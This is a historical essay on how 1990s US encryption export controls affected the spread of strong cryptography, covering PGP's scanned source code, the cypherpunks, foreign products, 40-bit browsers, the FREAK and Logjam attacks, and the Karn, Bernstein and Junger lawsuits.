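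The company printed version 5.0 as about 6,000 pages of code in 12 volumes and put them on sale in June 1997. Ståle Schumacher, a Norwegian who ran an international PGP website, and other activists bought a set, took it to Norway and organised the scanning. Optical character recognition makes mistakes, and a single wrong character can stop a program from working, so people had to check every page. According to Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008), more than 70 people across Europe spent over 1,000 hours on the work. About 20 of them finished the last damaged pages at a hackers' camp in the Netherlands. On 11 August the complete source code appeared on the University of Oslo's website. PC Week's *Encryption detour discovered* (1997) said this demonstrated the holes in US encryption policy.

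The second attempt went much faster, taking little more than one minute a page instead of about ten. Ingmar Camphausen (1998), in *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading*, published an explanation from Teun Nijssen of Tilburg University, who scanned version 5.5 with Schumacher. Nijssen and Schumacher needed roughly 100 hours between Christmas and 5 January to scan the books and correct 5,000 pages. They now had a scanner with an automatic feeder. More importantly, the company had redesigned the books, with visible marks for tabs and repeated spaces, and supplied a program that repaired common scanning errors.

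Scanning is therefore a fairly clean example of delay. The control postponed the lawful electronic copy of version 5.0 by about two months, and the delay shrank as people learned how to get round the rule. The effect was smaller for anyone willing to use an unlawful copy. While Schumacher was still scanning, The Irish Times reported in *Publish and be scanned* that version 5.0 was already on a Dutch server, presumably through illegal export. The volunteers spent 1,000 hours giving foreigners a legal right to software they could already download, a right that mattered to companies and careful users.

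### The cypherpunks

The cypherpunks were the largest organised group to form around these disputes. Tim May, a libertarian writer on cryptography, and the programmer Eric Hughes called the first meeting in September 1992. May recalls in *The Cyphernomicon* (1994), his guide for members, that PGP 2.0 came out the same week and that everyone at the meeting got a copy. John Gilmore hosted the group's mailing list on his own computer. Many members were students or programmers, and many were libertarians who expected encryption to weaken governments.

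Their motto was "Cypherpunks write code". Their main early success was the anonymous remailer, a program that receives an email, removes the sender's identity and forwards the message. Members also worked on digital money, with little success, and on tools for hiding one message inside another.

On 16 April 1993, seven months after the first meeting, the government announced the Clipper chip. Clipper would encrypt telephone calls, but two government agencies would keep the keys, and police with legal authority could obtain them and listen. Officials presented it as a voluntary standard, but many programmers expected the government to restrict other encryption once Clipper was in use. The cypherpunks called an emergency meeting, and its notes, *MEETING SUMMARY* (1993), record talk of boycotts and negative publicity. Opposition soon spread beyond the cypherpunks. After the White House approved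 Clipper in February 1994, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility received 47,000 electronic messages against it within a month.

Clipper certainly drew people into the opposition to encryption controls. May called it "a main unifying force" and quoted a warning that the engineer Phil Karn had sent in March 1993 to Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who favoured regulation. Karn was one of the people the backfire theory describes, and his warning made the same argument. He wrote that nothing could have "lit a bigger fire" than proposals to restrict encryption, and that many opponents had the technical skill to act on their beliefs.

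The code that followed gives it less support. On 31 May 1993 Finney complained that Clipper had forced the group's projects "onto the back burner" and that the motto was turning into "Cypherpunks write letters". May (1993), in *Clipperpunks Write Code?*, agreed that the group's strength lay in technical work, but guessed that many readers had joined because of Clipper and doubted that the campaign was taking anyone away from programming. More than a year later, though, the guide included a section on why there had been "few real achievements in crypto recently". May answered that nearly all new programs were variants of PGP or of remailers, and members had both before Clipper.

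The subscriber numbers are also modest. The list reached about 500 subscribers around 1993 and stayed between roughly 500 and 700 until at least September 1994, well into the fight over Clipper. cryptoanarchy.wiki's *What is the Cypherpunks Mailing List?* gives an estimate of 2,000 for 1997. May thought that many subscribers had found the list through magazine articles, including Steven Levy's 1993 Wired cover story, *Crypto Rebels*. Clipper made such articles more newsworthy, but so did PGP and the growth of the internet.

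The group's decline offers a rough test of what happens when restrictions are eased. Financial Cryptography argues that once the government relaxed its controls, the cypherpunks lost their "clear enemy" and dispersed, and that companies building secure software lost a ready supply of skilled programmers. If so, the restrictions had been holding together a pool of people willing to write free encryption software. James Donald, a reader, disagreed in the comments, arguing that the movement collapsed because secure systems turned out to be much harder to build, and easier for criminals to abuse, than members had expected. Both accounts come from participants looking back years later, and the timing of the decline fits either.

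### The RC4 disclosure

In September 1994 someone used an anonymous remailer to send source code for RC4 to the cypherpunks mailing list. RC4 was a fast cipher by Ron Rivest, one of the three inventors of RSA. RSA Data Security kept its workings secret and licensed it to companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Lotus. Others copied the code to Usenet. One of them, "David Sterndark" (1994), professed in *RC4 Source Code* to be "shocked, shocked" that cypherpunks had harmed America's security. Programmers tested the code and found it compatible with the real RC4.

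RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, told the Wall Street Journal that Customs and the FBI were investigating (Ralph King, *RSA Data Security Says Exposed Code Poses No Threat*, 1994). King wrote that someone had apparently broken a nondisclosure agreement. Gilmore, in *RC4* (1994), thought it more likely that someone had worked out the cipher from the compiled programs that customers bought. *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle* (1994), an editorial in the programmers' magazine DDJ, considered both explanations and did not choose between them.

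Export controls probably did not cause the leak. RSA had kept RC4 secret as what Bidzos called a "business decision", and the State Department was already letting companies export it with short keys. Gilmore pointed out that this left plenty of copies around the world to take apart. If the leak came from taking one apart, as he suggested, lawful exports could have supplied the copy, and a complete ban would have made the leak harder. This supports the point that a restriction deprives imitators of a product to study.

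But the leak did weaken the controls. The State Department limited the length of the key in exported products to keep their encryption weak. The posted code took the key's length as an input, so a programmer in any country could now build the strong version by choosing a longer key. Free software projects soon adopted the code, and the programmers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, kept a copy of the post, *RC4 Source Code* (1994), among its files.

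### Software written outside the United States

OpenSSL grew out of SSLeay, which Eric Young and Tim Hudson began in Australia in 1995. SSLeay was a free implementation of SSL, the method that the browser company Netscape devised for encrypting web traffic. American companies could generally export such software only with 40-bit keys, so SSLeay gave foreign programmers something they could not lawfully get from the United States. The American controls did not push the work to Australia, because Young already lived there. Developers in Australia also faced export controls. May quotes an Australian programmer, Matthew Gream, who found in 1994 that the local rules were as bad as the American ones and gave up hope of selling software abroad.

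An earlier project of Young's is better evidence that the controls created a substitute. MIT had written Kerberos, a system for checking the identity of users on a network, and to export it MIT stripped out the encryption and the parts of the program that called on it. Programmers called what remained "Bones". Young wrote the missing encryption and put it back, and people outside the United States could freely use the result, "eBones". Nobody would have needed eBones if MIT had been able to export the complete program, so the restriction caused the foreign version to exist. But foreign users had to wait for Young to finish it, so they got the capability later than they would have without the restriction.

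OpenBSD, a free operating system with strong encryption built in, is a weaker example. Theo de Raadt, who lived in Calgary, started it in 1995 after a quarrel, unrelated to export law, with the other leaders of a similar project, NetBSD. Export law did affect how the developers worked afterwards. Canada honoured US restrictions on software of American origin, so OpenBSD needed encryption code from people outside the United States. Being in Canada let the project ship that code to everyone, and the US controls helped make this a selling point.

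The motive is clearest for GnuPG, a free replacement for PGP. Its German author, Werner Koch, has said that he started it after hearing a 1997 talk by Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement. Stallman urged Europeans to write such a program because Americans could import one but could not export their own. But he also wanted a program with a free software licence, and PGP's licence restricted what people could do with the code, so a replacement would have been attractive even without export controls. Koch released a first version in December 1997 and version 1.0 in September 1999. The German economics ministry later paid for documentation and a Windows version, so a foreign government did support an alternative to American software, but the funding came too late to explain why Koch began.

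PGP had already been available abroad for more than six years when Koch released the first version of GnuPG. GnuPG therefore mainly gave foreigners better legal terms and a program independent of an American company, rather than a new capability.

Some American firms moved development abroad themselves. Sameer Parekh, who founded C2Net, a Californian company that sold secure web server software, wrote that his "solution" was to build a development team offshore. In early 1999 RSA Data Security opened an Australian subsidiary, hired Young and Hudson, and used the subsidiary to sell strong encryption that it could not ship from the United States. Both companies were plainly trying to avoid the export controls, because they already had American programmers and paid extra to employ foreign ones. These moves transferred skilled jobs and some control over the technology to other countries. It is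 less clear whether they increased the use of encryption, since the companies would presumably have sold the same customers American software if they could.

### The companies that complied

Programmers who defeated the controls were usually proud of it and wrote about it, but a company that quietly shortened the keys in its foreign edition had much less reason to publish an account. In a post quoted by Financial Cryptography, Parekh says that most companies "opted to sell broken products to their overseas customers". Parekh was a competitor and an activist, so the wording is unkind, but if the description is accurate, most companies obeyed the export controls, and PGP, C2Net and eBones were exceptions.

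Zimmermann told Congress in 1993 that other people "could have and would have" written a program like PGP. This supports the view that the controls were futile, and it conflicts with any claim that they were the reason such software existed. His remark about the "popularity kick" supports the view that the controls backfired, but it concerns only how many people used PGP once it was available.

Without the controls, Netscape, Microsoft and Lotus could have put strong encryption into the programs they were already selling abroad. Far fewer foreigners would have needed SSLeay or a scanned book, and many who never heard of either would have had strong encryption by default. The controls made encryption spread faster only if the users that PGP and the foreign projects gained because of them outnumbered the customers who received weakened products. The participants' letters and interviews contain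 hardly any figures for making that comparison.

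## Product surveys and measurements of encryption in use

Opponents of the export controls spent much of the 1990s counting foreign encryption products, and researchers later began testing how strongly websites encrypted their traffic. The counts show what a foreign buyer could find with some effort, but the website tests are better evidence of what most people used.

### Counting foreign products

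US officials had argued that American companies lost no sales because of the controls, since foreign companies sold nothing comparable. In May 1993 the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, commissioned a study to test this. Stephen Walker, whose company Trusted Information Systems (TIS) sold security software, presented the results to Congress that October. According to *Testimony by Stephen T. Walker* (1993), the researchers gathered product literature, trade articles and replies to requests posted on the internet, and phoned suppliers where they could to clarify technical points. They counted products that encrypted text, files or data, and left out voice and fax equipment.

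The survey found 264 foreign encryption products from 21 countries, including 86 from the United Kingdom and 33 from Germany. Of these, 123 used DES, the US government's standard 56-bit cipher, which American companies could rarely get permission to export. TIS also ordered encryption programs from Denmark, Germany, Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom, and all of them shipped within a few days. This is good evidence that an ordinary business could buy DES from a foreign supplier. It is weaker evidence about hostile states, because TIS had the programs sent to the United States. Walker guessed that the supplying countries still refused to sell to destinations on CoCom's prohibited list.

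TIS continued the count until December 1997. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues updated it at George Washington University in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999). They posted a call for information on mailing lists, including the cypherpunks' list, and found most of the new products with web search engines. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that opposed the controls, paid part of the cost.

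In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and his colleagues Seidel and Vijayakumar tried to repeat the exercise long after the controls had gone. They got about 600 entries by asking readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter, then searched Wikipedia, app stores and GitHub for more. They found 865 products from 55 countries, including the United States, but could not assign 15 to any country.

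| Count | Foreign products | US products | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, October 1993 | 264 | 288 | 48% |
| TIS, December 1997 | 656 | 963 | 41% |
| Hoffman and colleagues, June 1999 | 805 | not updated | unknown |
| Schneier and colleagues, February 2016 | 546 | 304 | 64% |

The foreign totals, usually the only figures cited from these surveys, rose quickly in the 1990s. But the American total rose faster between 1993 and 1997, so the foreign share fell while the controls were in force. By 2016, long after most of the controls had ended, the foreign share was much higher. One would expect the opposite pattern if the controls had driven the production of encryption software abroad. The methods changed too much between surveys for this to be strong evidence against the claim that the controls backfired, but the totals don't support that claim.

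The fall from 805 foreign products to 546 is also hard to interpret. It could mean that the controls had kept many foreign products on the market, but Schneier and colleagues suggest that the world needed fewer products once people could download software from anywhere. They also stress that neither survey was complete. The 1999 team had concentrated on finding new products and spent less time checking old entries, so its total may include some that no longer existed.

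### What a product count leaves out

A count gives every product the same weight. The 2016 list has one entry for OpenSSL, which much of the web relies on, and one for ArduinoSpritzCipher, a free Algerian tool for hobbyists' circuit boards.

The two sides disagreed about the quality of the foreign products. Walker called the ones that TIS bought "first rate implementations of DES". Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products comparable on average, but their discussion of quality describes no tests. The Commerce Department thought American encryption was better overall. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposed the controls, noted that this view drew on a classified survey of 28 products, and that officials had blacked out the analysis of the foreign ones. Schneier and colleagues relied on marketing material. An outsider can't check the claims from any of this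 evidence. A program that uses an excellent cipher can also still be insecure if it handles its keys badly.

Hoffman and colleagues found that at least 167 of the 805 foreign encryption products in 1999 used a cipher stronger than DES. This mattered because EFF had publicly cracked a DES key in July 1998. So at least a fifth of the foreign products offered clearly strong encryption.

In July 1993 a government representative told an advisory board that the availability of foreign products was not enough, and that someone had to assess their effect on the market. Walker replied that in similar decisions the Commerce Department asked only whether foreign products existed. That was a fair complaint about the legal standard, but the official was right that a count of products does not measure sales. Walker himself testified that American companies held 75 percent of the world market for packaged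 software. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which Hoffman and colleagues quote, found that American software still dominated world markets and that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose programs. If so, foreigners who kept buying American software got weaker protection, however many alternatives Walker's database listed.

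A count also can't show why anyone made the products. Hoffman and colleagues thought that a new technical standard had probably prompted much of the recent work on IPsec, a method of encrypting traffic between networks. Most of Japan's increase, from 6 products to 18, came from Mitsubishi, which had its own cipher to sell. Hoffman and colleagues recommended combining the product data with economic measures to separate the effects of regulation from those of internet growth and online commerce. Nobody knows how many products there would have been without export restrictions, so the 1999 survey could not show that the restrictions "did nothing to reduce their availability around the world", as Schneier and colleagues later said it did.

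Some foreign products did owe their market to the controls. Baltimore Technologies, a British and Irish company, sold a program called WebSecure that diverted traffic from weak export browsers through its own 128-bit encryption, which a strong browser would have made unnecessary. The German company Brokat is a more important example. In 1998 a committee advising the US government reported that Brokat had barely existed four years earlier. It had entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half the European market, and encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. Brokat is good evidence that a restriction can help a foreign rival grow and move into other products. But Netscape and Microsoft could have supplied the same banks with strong encryption if the law had let them, so the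 controls probably changed who supplied it more than how many banks used it.

Walker went further and told Congress that the controls had backfired, achieving "exactly the opposite effect" from the one intended, because good encryption was now available everywhere. Elsewhere in his testimony he argued that eavesdropping would keep getting harder whether the government dropped the controls or banned encryption at home. His survey fits this second claim, that the controls were futile, much better than the claim that they backfired.

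### The 40-bit editions

When a browser opens a secure connection using SSL, it sends the server a list of the ciphers it supports, and the server picks one. The connection can be no stronger than the best cipher both programs support. American companies sold 128-bit software at home and usually 40-bit editions abroad. A customer in Madrid with an export browser therefore usually got a 40-bit connection, even to a shop in New York with the best server available. An American customer of a Spanish shop that used an export server had the same problem.

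The 40-bit limit began as a concession to the industry in 1992, when the Software Publishers Association won quick export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. Walker explained that keys this short gave little protection. A machine that needed 176 years to try every 56-bit DES key could try every 40-bit key in less than a day, because 16 fewer bits means 65,536 times fewer keys.

In August 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez found the 40-bit key to an encrypted Netscape session that Hal Finney, the PGP contributor, had posted as a public challenge. The search took about eight days on more than a hundred computers. An intelligence agency with purpose-built machines could presumably have done it much faster.

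Customers who understood key lengths had already rejected the 40-bit products. TIS made a 40-bit version of its secure email program and got permission to export it, but Walker reported that the company could not find any customer, foreign or domestic, who would accept it. People browsing the web were less likely to notice weak encryption, because browsers displayed the same padlock for every SSL connection and a shopper could not easily tell a 40-bit connection from a 128-bit one.

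### Strong encryption on web servers

Netcraft, a British internet research firm, began surveying secure web servers in 1996. InternetNews' *Netcraft Survey Analyzes Use of Encrypted Transactions* reported one of the survey's first findings, that about one in three sites run by companies outside the United States could use 128-bit encryption. The article took this to mean that the controls had done little to inconvenience foreign businesses, but about two-thirds of those sites could not use 128-bit encryption. The survey also showed large differences between countries, some of which reflected local encryption laws.

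When the United States relaxed its rules in January 2000, more than 40 percent of sites outside the country still offered only weak encryption, according to Netcraft's *Most sites ready for SSL progress*. If the two figures are comparable, the share of foreign sites with strong encryption rose from about a third to somewhat under 60 percent while the controls were still in force. So the controls were already losing their effect on website operators, but still had some.

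Eric Murray, a Californian security consultant, tested 8,081 secure servers in 2000. Livingston's *Beware of Web servers' weak security standards* (2000) reported that Murray had rated 31.5 percent of them weak, while Murray gave 38 percent in a mailing-list post. Both figures overstate the effect of the export rules, because Murray also rated servers weak if their certificates (the files that prove a site's identity) had expired or had no independent backing. USENIX's *Changes In Deployment Of Cryptography, And Possible Causes* (2001), a summary of a talk by Murray, gives the more useful figure that about 25 percent of the servers used only export-grade keys and ciphers. About three-quarters of the servers, American and foreign together, therefore supported stronger encryption in 2000.

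Some of the weak servers were in the United States. Egghead, an American online retailer, told Livingston in September 2000 that it still used 40-bit encryption and planned to move to 128 bits, although export rules had never stopped it from using strong encryption at home. Many operators had not bothered to change. Murray said in Apache Today's *Weak Security Found in Many Web Servers* that there had been no reason since January for anyone to support only 40-bit ciphers.

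The best evidence that the controls had an effect of their own comes from Netcraft's March 2002 measurements of the public keys that servers use to prove their identity to browsers. A short key makes a server easier to impersonate. Netcraft's *Crypto regulations cast long shadow* reported short keys on 15.1 percent of secure sites in the United States, 26.5 percent in the United Kingdom, 31.9 percent in Spain and 41.1 percent in France. France had restricted encryption under its own laws until shortly before, so its figure can't be attributed to US controls alone.

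Canada is the most informative case, because American companies could export encryption software there but not to Europe. In Canada, 13.5 percent of sites had short keys, a slightly smaller share than in the United States. If short keys were more common abroad only because foreign operators were less careful, Canada's share should have been closer to Britain's. Canadian companies may also have resembled American ones in other ways, such as using the same suppliers and upgrading as often. Still, the comparison supports Netcraft's conclusion that the export rules had noticeably slowed the use of strong encryption outside the United States.

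Weak servers became rarer after the rules changed. When Murray repeated his survey in 2001, he rated 71 percent of servers strong, 5 percent medium and 23 percent weak, according to USENIX's *So, what is used?*. By 2006 fewer than 5 percent of secure servers were weak by Murray's definition. In a later Netcraft survey, about 0.2 percent of secure sites were limited to keys shorter than 128 bits. All these surveys cover only sites that had already set up encryption, so they can't show how quickly the rest of the web adopted it.

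The product counts and the server tests are compatible, because the controls failed against determined users but delayed strong encryption for ordinary ones. A foreign company that knew what it wanted could order DES by post in 1993, and anyone with an internet connection could download PGP. From the first SSL browsers until about 2000, a foreigner who used whatever encryption came with the browser often got 40-bit encryption.

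Schneier and colleagues make a similar distinction when they argue against laws that would force companies to put back doors in encryption products. They expect smart criminals to switch to foreign products, and the law to affect mostly people who don't worry about government surveillance and see no reason to switch. How badly the 1990s controls failed therefore depends on whom officials wanted to stop. The controls could not keep strong encryption from a careful terrorist, but if officials also wanted most foreign traffic to stay easy to read, the controls worked fairly well for several years.

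### FREAK and Logjam

Weak encryption options remained available after the rules that had required them ended. Designers had built export-grade ciphers into SSL and its successor, TLS 1.0, which the internet's standards body approved in 1999. A company that dropped them from its servers might lose customers with old browsers, and keeping them seemed harmless. *Change in secure SSL ciphers*, a notice from the web hosting company Tiger Technologies, explains that most servers, including the company's own, had kept accepting 40-bit and 56-bit connections for compatibility, on the principle of "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". *Cryptographic strength of ssl/tls servers*, a study of more than 19,000 servers, found that most still supported an obsolete version of SSL, export-grade ciphers or weak keys, although more than half also supported a strong modern cipher.

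On 3 March 2015, researchers announced the FREAK attack, which exploited these leftovers. Bugs in many browsers let an attacker positioned between a browser and a server make them use an export-grade key, even though both supported much stronger ones. The attacker could then break that key and read or alter the traffic. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) put the cost of breaking a server's export key at about $100.

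Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the whole internet for servers that still accepted the weak keys. These made up 36.7 percent of the servers whose certificates browsers trusted, 26.3 percent of all servers offering encrypted web pages, and 9.6 percent of the million most popular domains. Among trusted servers, the share had fallen to 6.5 percent a week later and 1.8 percent a year later. Many operators switched off the old option within days, which suggests that hardly anyone still needed it.

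These servers were exposed but not necessarily attacked, since an attack also required a vulnerable browser. In the days after the announcement, about 18 percent of 1.2 million page loads on the researchers' own test site came from vulnerable browsers. Adrian warns that this sample was biased, and browser makers were already releasing fixes.

A second attack, Logjam, followed later in 2015. It had the same effect but exploited a flaw in the design of TLS, so fixing browser bugs could not fully solve the problem. Halderman, Heninger and colleagues found that 8.4 percent of the million most popular domains were at risk, along with 3.4 percent of browser-trusted sites and 14.8 percent of the servers that pass email to one another using encryption. In March 2016 a third attack, DROWN, exploited a 1995 version of SSL that also contained export ciphers. Adrian reports that 22 percent of browser-trusted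 web servers were vulnerable when the researchers announced the attack.

Adrian argues that FREAK would never have existed if the government had lifted the rules before engineers designed the version of SSL that introduced the flaw. This seems right, since nobody would have had a reason to include deliberately weak keys. But FREAK also depended on browser bugs and on server operators leaving the old options on for fifteen years after the law stopped requiring them.

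The rules were meant to leave foreigners with weaker encryption than Americans. Yet a week after the FREAK announcement, the popular sites that still accepted export-grade keys included those of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission. An American with a vulnerable browser was as exposed on those sites as anyone else. The controls therefore weakened Americans' security too, whatever effect they had on how quickly encryption spread.

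### Privacy after the controls

In *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, Meredith Whittaker (2024), president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, argues that the end of the controls left companies to decide whom the encryption would protect. Whittaker disputes the usual view that it was a victory for privacy, but accepts that it was a victory "in a narrow sense", because researchers and companies could publish and use strong encryption without permission.

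In 1997 the Clinton administration published a plan for online commerce that endorsed advertising as a source of revenue and put no limits on private companies' collection of personal data. Companies quickly adopted SSL, which online shops needed to protect payments. The large email providers did not build in PGP, which would have stopped them from reading their customers' messages. Companies then accumulated far more information about people than the government could have gathered itself, and officials could ask for it. Whittaker suspects that security agencies accepted the end of the controls partly because they expected this access, but admits she has "no hard proof".

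Whittaker's claim that legal encryption was not enough to secure privacy is well supported, more so than the other claim in the argument. In 2022, for example, Meta gave police unencrypted messages that helped convict a Nebraska woman who had helped her daughter end a pregnancy. No export control had prevented Meta from encrypting those messages so that it could not read them.

The claim that the end of the controls helped create mass corporate surveillance is harder to accept. Whittaker argues that companies could not have built large online businesses and databases without strong encryption to protect them. But American companies could already use strong encryption at home, and the government had endorsed advertising two years before it gave up the controls. Advertisers can also track people across unencrypted pages, and keeping the controls would have left those pages just as open to advertisers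 and anyone else watching the network. A law limiting data collection would have addressed the problem more directly, and Congress could have passed one with or without export controls.

Whittaker does show that not every delay in encryption can be attributed to the controls. They are a good explanation for 40-bit browsers in the 1990s but a poor one for unencrypted email in 2010. The large email providers might well have left PGP out even without the controls, since they did so for years after they were free to include it. Several later improvements that Whittaker credits, including wider encryption of web traffic and strong encryption on iPhones and Android phones, followed Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance, more than a decade after the rules changed.

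## Court cases and the documents behind the 2000 liberalization

The United States lifted most of its encryption controls in January 2000, while three lawsuits against them were still in progress. Phil Karn, the engineer who had warned in 1993 that restrictions would provoke programmers, brought one, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein and the law professor Peter Junger brought the others. Bernstein won several rulings and Junger won an appeal, but no final appellate judgment struck the rules down.

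### The book and the disk

In February 1994 Karn asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, Bruce Schneier's textbook. Officials said he did not. In March he asked about a floppy disk containing source code printed in the same book. They told him the disk was a "defense article" on the US Munitions List, which also covers tanks and radar. Karn appealed twice within the department, lost both times and sued in September 1995.

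In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the trial judge, Charles Richey, ruled for the government. The arms export law barred courts from reviewing what officials put on the list, so Karn could argue only that the control violated the Constitution. Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered source code. But he found that the government wanted to stop foreigners from hiding their messages, not to suppress an idea. He therefore applied the lenient test that the Supreme Court had used in 1968 to uphold a ban on burning draft cards. Under that test, a rule is constitutional if it serves an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts speech no more than necessary.

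Karn argued that the control was futile because foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey declined to consider this because he thought the President should judge the danger of spreading encryption, as a matter of foreign policy. He added that Karn could not genuinely dispute that foreign intelligence targets would have more encryption products without the control. Richey thus assumed the opposite of the backfire claim without weighing any evidence. The government could therefore win in court without proving that the controls worked.

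Richey also thought it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, because Karn conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort. Karn mocked the distinction on his website, *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000), under the heading "Only Americans Can Type!" But the distinction did cause some delay, since the volunteers who scanned PGP 5.0 in 1997 took about two months.

Karn's case never produced a final ruling on the controls. An appeals court sent it back in 1997 because the rules had changed, and Judge Richey died that March. Karn (1999) told a cryptography mailing list in *Good news in my crypto case* that the new judge had allowed him to demand evidence from the government and had granted a hearing. The January 2000 rules then let him export the code on his disk, and he agreed to let the court dismiss the case, writing that "for all practical purposes I got everything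 I wanted".

### Bernstein's licence to publish

The export controls helped inspire the program at the centre of Bernstein's case. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he noticed that the rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that nobody can practically reverse. He designed Snuffle, a method for building an encryption system out of any suitable hash function, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. This is a clear but small example of a restriction prompting someone to write encryption code. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) that the Snuffle code left out the hash function and could not encrypt anything until somebody added one.

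The rules then discouraged Bernstein from publishing Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence, and officials classed Snuffle as a defense article. He asked again in 1993, listing his mathematics paper separately from the code, and they replied that every item was a defense article. They did not tell him the paper was free of the controls until June 1995, four months after he sued, so for about 20 months he had good reason to think he needed an arms licence to publish it.

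Judge Marilyn Hall Patel heard the case in San Francisco, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In April 1996 she refused to dismiss it and held that source code is speech. *Bernstein wins, sort of* (Brockmeier, 2003) quotes her comparison of programming languages to "German or French". In December 1996 she ruled in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996) that the State Department's licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that it made people get permission before speaking.

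A licensing system for speech can be lawful, but the Supreme Court has required safeguards. Officials must decide within a short, fixed time, the applicant must have quick access to a court, and the government must go to court and prove its case to stop the speech. The State Department's system lacked these safeguards. The government had just moved control of most encryption exports to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein challenged the new rules too. In August 1997 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck them down because they also lacked the safeguards, but Judge Patel suspended her order while the government appealed.

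The government's lawyers admitted that, with printed code exempt, the rules made exporting harder "only for the more inept". In her 1997 ruling, Patel reasoned that this defeated the rules' purpose, because the most dangerous adversaries would be the most willing to type or scan the code. Richey had treated the same extra effort as a reason to uphold the distinction between printed and electronic code. The browser evidence suggests that Patel was right about determined users, though small obstacles did hold back ordinary ones.

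On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with Patel by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that source code also controls computers. Fletcher answered that people can read source code, while a computer cannot run it until another program translates it into object code. She added that code can have a function and still be protected as speech. The rules gave officials 90 days to decide on a licence, but the limit did not apply if they referred the application to the President, and applicants could not challenge the decision in court.

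Fletcher called this a narrow ruling. She said that much software is not expressive and left open whether object code is. She also noted that the government had not claimed that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security. Proof of such a danger could justify even a prior restraint.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics use source code to discuss ideas, but thought most people who export encryption code want to supply a working tool. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own work, but would not have struck them down for everyone. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher but said that Nelson's view had some validity and that the Supreme Court might need to settle the question.

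The case also produced some evidence that the controls silenced people. Junger told the court that he had censored his own publications for fear of breaking the rules. Fletcher also quotes a 1996 report by the National Research Council, in which software companies said they had "considerable incentive" to keep their complaints private because they depended on the officials who granted licences. Litigants and companies had reasons to exaggerate, but their accounts suggest the controls suppressed some code and opposition while provoking more of both.

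Fletcher's ruling never took effect. On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit's chief judge announced in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (Hug, 1999) that a larger panel would rehear the case, and he withdrew the May opinion. The new rules came out before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to Patel in April 2000, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

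Bernstein filed a new complaint in January 2002, arguing that the remaining rules were still too burdensome. The government's lawyer told Patel that officials did not want researchers at a conference to email them every time they changed an algorithm. In 2003 she dismissed the case because Bernstein faced no concrete threat of prosecution. Bernstein (2003) stressed in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* that Patel had not decided whether the current rules were constitutional and had left him free to return to court if the government threatened him.

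### Junger's appeal

Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and wanted to put encryption programs on his website. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but would need one for an electronic copy containing the same code. A district court ruled against him in 1998 because it considered what encryption code does more important than what it expresses.

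The Sixth Circuit reversed this in April 2000. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He did not strike down the rules. He said that national security can outweigh free speech, found that the record did not settle whether it did here, and sent the case back to the lower court to consider the January 2000 rules.

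Junger's case is a better precedent than Bernstein's because the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in Bernstein, while the Sixth Circuit did not withdraw its opinion in Junger. Junger apparently made this point in a comment in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*.

Martin also said the government would have to show that the harm was "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule would directly reduce it. Under this test, a judge could ask whether foreigners already had equivalent software, a question Richey had refused to consider. But the government had already abandoned its strictest rules, and Martin was describing how a court should judge the amended ones.

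### From munitions to notifications

The government revised its encryption rules repeatedly during these lawsuits.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| Before November 1996 | The State Department licenses most encryption as a munition, with exceptions for some uses, such as cash machines, and some mass-market software |
| November and December 1996 | The Commerce Department takes over nonmilitary encryption and allows 56-bit exports from companies that promise to develop key recovery |
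| September 1998 | The White House drops the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products |
| December 1998 | Wassenaar members agree to free encryption of up to 56 bits and control stronger products |
| September 1999 | The White House announces that companies will be able to export encryption of any strength to most private customers after a review |
| January 2000 | The new rules take effect and also free publicly available source code |

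President Clinton ordered the transfer of commercial encryption controls to the Commerce Department on 15 November 1996, a few weeks before Patel's first ruling against the licensing system. The department normally regulates civilian goods with military uses, so the move suggested that the government no longer regarded commercial encryption as a weapon. But the order required the department to treat encryption more strictly than other software. The department's exemption for most publicly available software did not cover encryption software. Clinton also declared that encryption exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad.

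The new rules let companies export products with 56-bit keys, after a one-time review, while they worked on a key recovery system they had committed to develop. Key recovery, a more flexible successor to the Clipper chip, gives an approved party a way to obtain the key to an encrypted message so that police with legal authority can read it. In return for this limited relaxation, officials wanted eventual access to messages protected by stronger encryption.

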